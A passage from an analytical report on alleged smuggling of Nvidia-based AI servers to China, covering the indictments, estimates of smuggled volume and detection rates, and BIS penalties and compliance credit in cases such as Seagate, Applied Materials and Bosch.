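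The Department of Justice sets out the allegations in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

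As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. The defendants allegedly helped produce false data-centre leases to show that Company-1 had room for everything it was buying, so the team evidently wanted to know whether it did. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing what the auditors could see and arranging for a "friendly" auditor.

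EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team went to look for the servers in August 2025 and counted 2,107. Prosecutors allege that the auditors counted non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

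Auditors who only count boxes can notice missing ones but not ones that contain the wrong thing. The auditors might have discovered the replicas by switching a few on. They could also have asked why a company would spend so much on thousands of servers and leave them in a warehouse, where they would quickly lose value. A customer with no apparent plan to install its purchases is one of BIS's oldest red flags.

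The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for 19 December 2025. The day before, a camera allegedly recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers onto replicas, some of them left over from the August audit. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm during the inspection and answered questions. It is unclear whether the inspectors believed him. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and it brought charges three months later.

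#### What Sun admitted

Sun has pleaded guilty to the three original counts and to a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says he entered the plea in court on 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony on request, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

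By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that he took part in a conspiracy. His plea does not confirm every detail in the indictment or prove the case against anyone else. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's testimony could be very important if Liaw goes to trial, though a defence lawyer would point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence.

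#### The link to Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment, which adds a Chinese national, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants acted partly on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant, but Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) says this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling allegations.

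Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors allege that he used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department says one of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

According to the new charges, the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, but orders allegedly continued, including one for 1,000 servers for a customer in China (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*). A hold on one customer does little if the same buyers can order under another name.

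Nvidia did not block Megaspeed until June 2025, about four months after the server maker's hold. According to Fortune, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia blocked Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes. If the server maker had told Nvidia about its doubts in February, Nvidia might have asked to see inside the boxes sooner. No general rule required the server maker to tell Nvidia or BIS.

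#### Super Micro's position

Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published the day the first indictment became public, Super Micro stressed that it was not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later said that the three men had deceived the company. Super Micro cut ties with them, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the compliance programme. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports the company's claim that senior management did not know about the illicit sales.

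If the charges against Liaw are true, that claim cannot include him, because he was a senior vice president and a director. The indictment supports Super Micro's account in one respect by describing the compliance team as a target of the deception. But BIS could still argue that Liaw's knowledge counts as the company's. The case also shows how a firm's incentives can differ from its employees'. The compliance staff were trying to stop sales that, if prosecutors are right, the head of business development was trying to complete.

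### The order that fell through in Atlanta

In a case from Atlanta, two companies asked questions and the servers never shipped. The Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes complaints that prosecutors filed in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly planned to buy AI servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China.

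In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not destined for China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The seller became suspicious that month when English emailed to ask it to include Zheng and Kelly in a discussion of the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. In February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale never went through.

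The seller had a signed certificate and a large payment, and it became suspicious partly by luck, because English copied in the wrong people. The chip maker depended much less on such a mistake because, in its review, it tried to confirm that the Thai customer was real. In earlier messages, Kelly had told the others that they needed to supply more details about the company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. A seller that only collected the documents might have been satisfied with them.

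In April 2024, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, and signed another certificate. That sale failed too, though the Justice Department does not explain why. Prosecutors brought charges almost two years later. In the meantime, if the allegations are correct, the three men were free to approach other sellers.

### Buyers inside the United States

The Atlanta defendants told their supplier that the servers were going abroad. A smuggler can avoid disclosing this by having an American company buy the hardware first. The supplier then makes a domestic sale, which needs no export licence, and only the buyer deals with customs.

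The largest case of this kind may be in Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official said Lui sold them to the Chinese government. EconoTimes reports that the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left the United States, because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time.

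A customs officer who read those papers carefully would have had no reason to stop the shipments. Since 19 November 2026, the same papers would also need to show a licence or an American buyer that qualifies for the exemption. This makes it harder to falsely declare either country as the destination, but Lui's alleged method would still work for any country where AI servers need no licence.

In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. One Houston firm and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. Comparing the box with the export declaration would not reveal the relabelling, because both give the same false description, but an inspector who opened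 the box and recognised the hardware could detect it.

Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company that allegedly bought chips for China, had never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says the company received about $4 million in wire transfers from Chinese firms. Without access to a foreign data centre, a bank could see the transfers and a seller could have asked why an estate agent wanted AI chips.

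EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in the five US matters it reviewed, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key prosecution evidence. It does not identify the case or give the court's reason. Such a ruling can badly damage a smuggling case because prosecutors rely heavily on private messages to prove that a defendant knew the goods were going to China. The value of the goods in an indictment is therefore only an upper limit on what the government may eventually prove.

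### Cases in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore arrested three men in 2025 over servers worth $390 million and charged them with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute people for lying to a seller under its own law.

End-user certificates can help prosecutors even though they rarely prevent a sale. Smugglers will sign false ones, as English allegedly did twice. But if a supplier asks where the servers are going and records the answer, prosecutors have a specific false statement to use in court, which is much more than they have when the supplier never asks.

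On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees in Taiwan, and allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

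If the reports are right, both this case and the one in New York involve employees of the companies that were supposed to do the checking. Most compliance systems screen customers rather than employees, and employees who know the system can tell a customer which documents it needs.

### Estimates of the total

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that is detected. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, is the best-known attempt to estimate how many chips get through. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

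The figure comes from a probabilistic model. Grunewald and Fist collected reported cases, allowed for doubt about whether each report was true, and extrapolated to unreported cases. The result is a range of possible totals with a probability attached to each. They say it is not a count of confirmed shipments.

Much of the evidence comes from journalists. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another order worth $103 million. A founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. People in the trade are well placed to observe smuggling, but the founder's national total is a guess, and chip sellers may exaggerate how easily they can get stock.

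Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. Together the listings implied roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and some may have nothing to sell. The listings may also miss some chips, because a broker with a regular customer has no need to advertise.

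Prices may be more informative than either source. According to reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. If officials were stopping a large share of shipments, smugglers would have to charge more for the rest to cover their losses and the risk of prison. The small premium suggests that smugglers in 2024 did not expect to lose many shipments.

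The paper is less persuasive when it points out that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China were trained on Chinese chips. Developers could have trained the other 20 on Nvidia chips bought before the controls, or on slower ones that Nvidia sold to China legally. The figure shows how much they wanted American hardware, which gave them a reason to smuggle it, but it doesn't measure how much they smuggled.

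The paper is also not quite consistent about its uncertainty. It states that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although its own range starts at 10,000. The full range is the better guide. It implies that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Smuggling could therefore have been anything from a minor source of China's computing power to one of its main sources.

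Their earlier forecast shows how hard smuggling is to predict. In October 2023 they gave a 50 per cent chance that, if smugglers made a concerted effort, more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year is 11 times as high.

Court records since then make the lowest figures harder to believe for 2025. The $120 million order works out at $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server:

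$120 million ÷ 2,400 = $50,000

At that price, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 contained about 10,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one group moved as many chips in about three weeks as the low estimate gives for all smuggling in 2024. Newer chips cost more, which would reduce the number somewhat.

These figures cover only chips that physically enter China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, so they understate Chinese developers' access to American hardware.

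### Nvidia's objections

FDD quotes Nvidia as dismissing reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claiming there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In 2025, sceptics could fairly have said that the high estimates rested largely on anonymous brokers and online advertisements. The claim that there is no evidence is much harder to defend now that Sun and the Houston exporter have pleaded guilty.

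The guilty pleas do not show that the median estimate of 140,000 chips in a year is right. Nvidia could accept that smugglers exist and still doubt that number. Its sales records would help settle this, because the company knows how many chips it sold to each direct customer and which customers later asked for support. Outside researchers cannot see those records.

Nvidia has also argued that a data centre built from smuggled chips makes little commercial sense, because the company will not service it. Buyers evidently accepted this disadvantage, since they were paying about the American price for the hardware. They may have found engineers elsewhere or bought spares.

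Huang made a different argument to the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026. Oreskovic reports that he testified that diversion was difficult for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". This matches the alleged route in the Super Micro case, in which Nvidia sold to Super Micro, Super Micro sold to Company-1, and Company-1 sold to the Chinese buyers.

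But a chip designer's distance from the buyer matters less if the people arranging the sale are closer to the designer. Liaw was an executive at one of Nvidia's direct customers, and Taiwanese prosecutors have reportedly accused a manager at Nvidia. In the Atlanta case, the chip designer looked into an order that another company had taken and failed to find the supposed user in Thailand. Such checks cost money and would not catch everyone, but they show that a chip designer can sometimes investigate buyers beyond its direct customers.

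Nvidia now seems to be acting on part of this criticism. Besides requiring location software for foreign neoclouds, it said in a 4 December notice that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, according to Second Order by TKN.

### A rough detection rate

Dividing the value of the servers in criminal cases by the estimated value of the whole trade gives a rough idea of how much smuggling officials detect:

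detection rate = value in criminal cases ÷ estimated value smuggled

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be worth $7 billion at $50,000 per chip. Most of the shipments in the big US cases took place in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison should cover both years. If smugglers moved as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, the two-year total would be $14 billion.

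The total value in criminal cases depends on how much of the Super Micro case is included. A cautious total is $970 million, made up of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors tied to specific weeks in 2025, $300 million from Los Angeles and $160 million from Houston. A generous total, which includes everything Company-1 bought, is about $2.96 billion. The table lists "several hundred thousand" chips as 300,000.

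| Chips smuggled per year | Value over two years | Detection rate, cautious count | Detection rate, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 97% | Over 100% |
| 140,000 | $14 billion | 7% | 21% |
| 300,000 | $30 billion | 3% | 10% |

The top row is hardly credible, because officials would have to have found nearly all smuggling on the cautious count and more than all of it on the generous one. If the charges are broadly true, smuggling in these two years was well above the low estimate. The other two rows give detection rates between 3 and 21 per cent, a range too wide to support a precise claim.

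The Super Micro case accounts for most of the estimated detection rate. If investigators had missed it, the rate in the middle row would be about 3 per cent. A single new indictment of similar size could double the cautious figure.

The present rate is also too low because charges lag behind the smuggling. Prosecutors took more than two years to bring charges over the first Atlanta order, so some smuggling from 2025 may not reach court until 2027 or later. If half of the cases that officials will eventually bring are still under investigation, the cautious rate would rise from 7 to 14 per cent.

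The estimate of the whole trade is also a problem, because it is itself extrapolated from known cases. If journalists and investigators tend to find the same kind of smuggler, such as one who deals in large orders and is indiscreet, both the numerator and the denominator will leave out the others. The assumption about 2025 could also be badly wrong in either direction. Nvidia's newer chips were in great demand in China, while from May the United States let most of Southeast Asia buy chips without a licence.

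Including foreign cases raises the rate slightly. Adding Singapore's $390 million of servers brings the cautious figure for the middle row to nearly 10 per cent, though some of those servers may also appear in American investigations.

The probability in Becker's formula is the chance that the company pays, which is different from even a reliable detection rate. Most of the rates in the table are above the 5 per cent at which the company in the earlier example broke even. But the criminal cases are mainly against individuals and small firms, and prosecutors have not charged the large company that sold the $2.5 billion worth of servers. A board looking only at these cases might reasonably conclude that the risk falls on its employees.

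### Orders that never shipped

Criminal cases are useful for learning how checks fail, but they are a poor guide to how often checks work, because orders that sellers refuse usually leave no public record.

Court records and estimates of how many chips reach China do not show what share of smugglers' orders sellers stop. Suppose smugglers place 100 orders, compliance staff refuse 90, ten ship, and investigators find two. If smugglers instead placed only ten orders and compliance staff refused none, ten would still ship, and investigators might again find two. The court records would look the same in both cases, and so would even a perfect estimate of the number of chips reaching China.

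Sellers probably turn away many doubtful buyers without telling anyone. They have little reason to publicise a refusal, since an accusation against a customer could be wrong, and no general rule requires them to report refused orders to BIS. The Atlanta case is a rare exception, and it became public only because investigators pursued people whose orders had failed.

A count of refusals would help, but it would overstate what compliance staff achieve. English allegedly came back within months under another company's name, and the orders linked to Megaspeed allegedly continued after the hold, yet each refusal would count as a success. BIS would need to know where the buyer went next to determine whether a refusal kept any servers out of China.

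## Penalties against companies and the credit given for compliance programmes

BIS has fined several large companies for selling to Chinese customers on the Entity List, but the biggest recent cases concern hard drives, design software, chip-making machines and sensors, not AI servers. They are still the best guide to what a server maker might pay, because BIS would apply the same law and penalty guidelines.

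The four main settlements differ greatly in how the penalty compares with the unlawful sales.

| Company | Settlement | Unlawful sales | Penalty set by BIS | Penalty ÷ sales | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 | No |
| Cadence | July 2025 | About $45 million | $95 million | 2.1 | No |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | No |
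| Bosch | June 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | Yes |

### What the companies did

Seagate, an American company, sold more than seven million hard drives to Huawei in 2020 and 2021. It made them abroad and thought the foreign direct product rule applied only to equipment used in the last stage of manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule covered earlier stages too. Seagate's two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed, which should have made Seagate doubt its reading. BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, let Seagate pay it over five years, and estimated that it was more than twice the profit on the sales. Carlson and Huneke, who write about compliance, called the penalty "a new paradigm" and expected later penalties to be higher.

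Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, received a more direct warning in September 2020, when BIS told it in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company had been preparing since the spring to move the final assembly of some machines from Massachusetts to South Korea. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company then sent equipment for 54 machines to SMIC through South Korea without a licence, and tried to send equipment for two more.

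Applied Materials believed that the work in Korea made the machines foreign products and so put them outside the EAR. It relied on a test from customs law, which asks whether work in a country has "substantially transformed" the goods. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) points out that the EAR contain no such test, but also do not define "U.S. origin" or "foreign made". Many exporters had used the customs test to fill the gap. BIS rejected it because nearly all the parts had come from the United States.

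The German engineering company Bosch misread the same rule as Seagate. Two of its subsidiaries sold motion sensors and car software to Huawei 109 times between 2020 and 2024. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces most of the sales to one email from August 2020, in which a compliance employee told the sensor subsidiary that its products needed no licence if they contained less than 25 per cent American content. That test comes from a different rule. The foreign direct product rule instead depends on the equipment used to make the product, and Bosch and its suppliers used equipment based on American technology.

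Others tried to correct the mistake. Within weeks, a supplier twice warned the subsidiary that its products might be off limits to Huawei. Bosch's American compliance staff sent a questionnaire that would probably have exposed the error, but an executive replied that the team was too busy with the chip shortage to answer. In 2021 a second compliance employee gave the factory the right advice, but the executive sent the factory the old email instead.

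Bosch received the most telling warning in June 2023, when a prospective supplier said that Bosch could not sell products containing the supplier's chips to Huawei without authorisation, and mentioned Seagate's $300 million fine. A Bosch compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy", and the subsidiary's managing director decided that the supplier was unsuitable. The fine had evidently influenced the supplier, but Bosch's sales continued for another 15 months.

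Seagate, Applied Materials and Bosch knew they were selling to Huawei or SMIC but wrongly believed they needed no licence, which is no defence under strict liability. The Cadence case instead depended on whether the company had reason to know that its customer was a Chinese military university. Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for "Reason to Know"* describes local employees rerouting sales through front companies. Cadence's lawyers eventually found the warning signs and worked to end the relationship. But according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company then exported to another business linked to the same customer, and BIS counted this among 61 violations.

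All four companies sold to the forbidden customer or to a front for it. BIS fined none of them over resale by an independent buyer, which is the usual problem with AI servers. Some smaller cases are closer to this situation. Kharon (2026) describes penalties of about $1.5 million each against Exyte, a German company whose Chinese subsidiary used local distributors to supply SMIC, and Coastal PVA, a Californian company that sold to SMIC partly through distributors.

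### How BIS sets a penalty

Under guidelines it revised in September 2024, BIS sets a starting penalty based on whether the violation was "egregious" and whether the company reported it before the government found out. A violation is more likely to be egregious if the company acted wilfully or recklessly, if managers knew what was happening, or if the sale seriously undermined the purpose of the controls. The table gives the highest starting penalty in each case and what it would be for $100 million of unlawful server sales.

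| | Company reported itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the sales ($50 million) | The value of the sales ($100 million) |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum ($100 million) | The legal maximum ($200 million) |

BIS can then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation, earlier violations, the quality of the compliance programme and the chance that BIS would have granted a licence.

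Bosch's penalty of $36,184,680 is almost exactly half the $72,369,361 in sales at issue. Half is the highest starting figure under the guidelines for a non-egregious violation that a company reports. Applied Materials paid twice its sales at issue, the most the law allows, and so paid four times as much as Bosch per dollar of sales. Under the guidelines, Bosch's penalty would have been halved once because it reported the violation and again because BIS took a milder view of its conduct.

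That milder view is open to question. Applied Materials rearranged its production around a warning sent directly to it, which looks worse than confusion. But Bosch kept selling to Huawei for four years despite repeated warnings, and BIS could plausibly have called that reckless. If it had, Bosch's starting penalty could have been twice as high even with the disclosure. A server maker deciding whether to report a violation therefore cannot be sure how much reporting will reduce its penalty.

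BIS has also made it riskier for companies not to report violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* lists changes under the Biden administration that included a tougher self-disclosure policy and an end to settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the charges. Under the tougher policy, BIS treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

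It is hard to tell whether the policy has led to more self-disclosures. The enforcement summary for fiscal year 2025 in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures, but not the number of self-disclosures. Publishing that number each year, with the share that concerned serious violations, would take BIS little effort and help show whether the discounts work.

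### What a compliance programme must contain

Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists eight elements of an effective compliance programme: commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, a procedure for deciding which exports need a licence, record-keeping, training, audits, procedures for handling and correcting violations, and an up-to-date manual. BIS does not prescribe the same programme for every company, so a reseller with ten employees does not need a compliance department as large as Dell's.

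BIS gives credit only if the programme worked to some degree. It asks whether the programme uncovered the problem and stopped further violations, and whether the company then fixed the weakness. Applied Materials had a programme that BIS described as tailored to its risks, and had applied for more than 1,100 licences. But its trade staff had helped to plan the Korean route, and the company paid the maximum penalty. Its experience with licences may have counted against it, because it showed that the company knew how to apply for one.

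Bosch had written procedures too, but very few people to carry them out. For most of the period, only one of its more than 400,000 employees had advising on US export controls as their main job, and a second helped part-time. Nobody had to review the August 2020 advice when new facts emerged. Employees signed suppliers' certificates without realising that the restrictions in them applied to Huawei. Bosch also blocked Huawei orders automatically, but compliance staff kept releasing them because of the mistaken email.

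A server maker's compliance staff could make the same mistake. If they clear a distributor in January and the company gets a support call from China in June, someone with the authority to stop the next order has to reopen the January decision. An automatic hold does little good if staff lift it because of the earlier clearance.

BIS gave Bosch credit mainly for what it did after discovering the violations. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), this included halting the sales immediately and disclosing them promptly. Bosch also added 66 people to its compliance organisation. It is sensible to reward these steps, but doing so gives companies little reason to hire compliance staff before a violation, and a company that expects such credit may be tempted to wait until one occurs.

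Settlements can also force a company to improve its compliance. Applied Materials' settlement requires it to complete two internal audits of its China-related sales, give BIS the findings and continue its enhanced training, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). BIS reported in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at the company. Losing a job is closer to a personal penalty than a fine on the employer is, and managers at other companies have probably noticed the departures.

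### What the Justice Department offers

The Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles criminal export cases, adopted a department-wide policy on corporate enforcement on 30 March 2026. According to *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, a company that voluntarily discloses a violation to the division, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can now presume that prosecutors will decline to charge it. The presumption weakens if the case has aggravating features, such as especially serious harm.

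Bosch was the first company to benefit. In a letter of 15 June 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) based its decision not to prosecute on Bosch's disclosure, its cooperation, its repairs to the compliance programme and the $36 million civil penalty. Bosch had contacted the department and BIS during its internal investigation. The letter does not protect individual employees, and prosecutors can reopen the case if they learn something that changes their view.

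As a condition, Bosch had to give up its $11.4 million pre-tax profit from the sales. This sounds like an addition to the fine, but the two agencies credited each other's payments. Prosecutors counted $7.8 million of the money paid to BIS towards the $11.4 million, and BIS reduced its own bill by the $3.6 million that remained:

$32.6 million to BIS + $3.6 million to the Treasury = $36.2 million

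Bosch therefore paid the same total as if BIS had acted alone, a little over three times the profit. Holland & Knight (2026) considers this a significant penalty for non-wilful mistakes, even after the reduction.

It is less clear how much Bosch gained from the promise of no prosecution, because prosecutors would have had to prove wilfulness and Bosch maintained that its staff had only made mistakes. A server maker that discovers a sales manager hiding a Chinese customer has much more to gain from a declination, but it also risks more by telling prosecutors what the manager did. No comparable company has yet publicly tested the policy in an AI chip case.

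Companies that narrowly miss the conditions can still get a "near-miss" agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge them in return for payment and other commitments. Extreme Networks, a networking equipment maker, got the first such agreement. MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case* reports that the company had sold equipment and services to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, puts the penalties from the Justice Department and the Treasury at more than $2.5 million.

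### Cutting a company off from American supplies

The most powerful penalty BIS has used against a large company was a ban on American supplies. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American goods to Iran. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion from three US agencies, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year ban on American supplies, known as a denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

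ZTE told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid most of them their full bonuses. In April 2018 BIS activated the ban, and within a month ZTE, which depended on American chips, announced that it had stopped its main operations. After President Trump intervened, BIS agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. ZTE also had to accept a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years.

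The ban that nearly closed ZTE in a month clearly frightened the company more than a billion-dollar fine, but its severity also made it hard to keep in place. ZTE had tens of thousands of employees, customers around the world and a government willing to argue for it. A denial order against a major server maker would create similar problems, since it would cut off supplies to data centre operators that had done nothing wrong and might strengthen the maker's foreign competitors.

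BIS has therefore mostly threatened companies with export bans rather than imposing them. It suspended a three-year denial order against Applied Materials but can activate it if the company breaks the settlement. Bosch could have lost its export privileges for a year if it had failed to pay its penalty. A suspended order suits a solvent company with a lot of American business, and it lets BIS respond to a second violation without negotiating from the start. ZTE's experience makes the threat credible, though it also gives companies some hope that politicians would rescue them.

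### The missing penalties in the AI chip trade

The largest potential penalty in the chip trade has not been imposed. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* cites a 2025 Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over chips that reached a company on the Entity List. Under the legal maximum of twice the sales, a $1 billion fine would require sales of at least $500 million. Neither the landmark cases listed in BIS's annual report nor Miller & Chevalier's review of enforcement up to June 2026 includes a penalty against TSMC. The inquiry may still be open, or BIS may have dropped it without an announcement.

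The case would be important for server makers because TSMC reportedly sold to a customer that was not itself on the list. A large fine would suggest that BIS expects a manufacturer to investigate who is behind an order. If BIS has dropped the case, it may have been unable to prove that TSMC had reason to know.

No large AI server maker or distributor is publicly known to have paid a corporate penalty for diversion to China. The nearest example is the Houston firm that pleaded guilty in October 2025, but it was a small exporter that took part in the smuggling. In a statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. They also cited record penalties in export control cases generally, but named no fine on a server maker or distributor. Super Micro did plead guilty in 2006, but to exporting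 computer motherboards to Iran, and it paid less than $300,000 in fines.

The lack of penalties so far may be partly a matter of time. BIS settled with Seagate about a year and a half after the company's last unlawful sale, with Bosch after nearly two years, with Applied Materials after three and a half and with Cadence after almost five. At that pace, penalties for servers that went to China in the spring of 2025 could arrive any time between late 2026 and 2030. Officials may also want to finish the criminal cases first, so that the companies' lawyers do not learn too much about the evidence.

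A server maker that lawfully sells to a distributor in Southeast Asia is rarely liable for what happens to the servers afterwards. If BIS could attribute the knowledge alleged against Liaw to Super Micro, the maximum civil fine would be $1.02 billion, twice the value of the servers that prosecutors tied to a few weeks in 2025. Voluntary disclosure could have halved that, but it generally has to come before the government discovers the violation, so Super Micro has probably lost the chance.

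An export-control case can hurt a company even without a fine. Alvarez & Marsal report that Super Micro's investors sued it within about a week of the first indictment, alleging that it had hidden unlawful sales to China and weaknesses in its compliance programme. An inquiry can also affect sales. According to the joint statement, BIS asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The timing does not prove that the request caused Nvidia to stop, but the request cost BIS far less than a prosecution would have.

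### Penalty totals

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. It calls this an 18-fold increase, although the rounded figures give an increase of about 20-fold.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |

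Cadence paid 88 per cent of the civil penalties BIS collected for 2025. The rest came to about $13 million, little more than the 2024 total. BIS completed 53 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, and the penalties in cases other than Cadence's averaged about $250,000, less than the assumed price of one AI server.

Comparison with 2024 also makes the 2025 civil total look large. Seagate's 2023 penalty alone was nearly three times the 2025 total, and penalties against Applied Materials and Bosch came to $289 million in the first half of 2026. Yearly totals therefore depend mostly on whether a very large case closes that year, and such cases usually concern sales made several years earlier.

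The criminal figures are an even weaker measure of how BIS treats companies that sell technology. The convictions in BIS's report for fiscal year 2025 include a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy that involved drones sent to Mexico, and a cocaine conspiracy that involved exported aircraft. These cases belong in BIS's work, but a server maker's board would learn little from them. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, which is better evidence of a general increase in enforcement because one large payment cannot inflate the count.

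### Higher fines or clearer rules

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, wants heavier penalties. He has said that companies too often treat BIS's penalties as a "mere cost of doing business" (quoted by Alvarez & Marsal). In written testimony to a House subcommittee in February, Peters (2026) compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 per violation with the roughly $1.2 million that the government can impose under the law on arms exports, and asked Congress to consider a higher maximum for the controls that BIS enforces.

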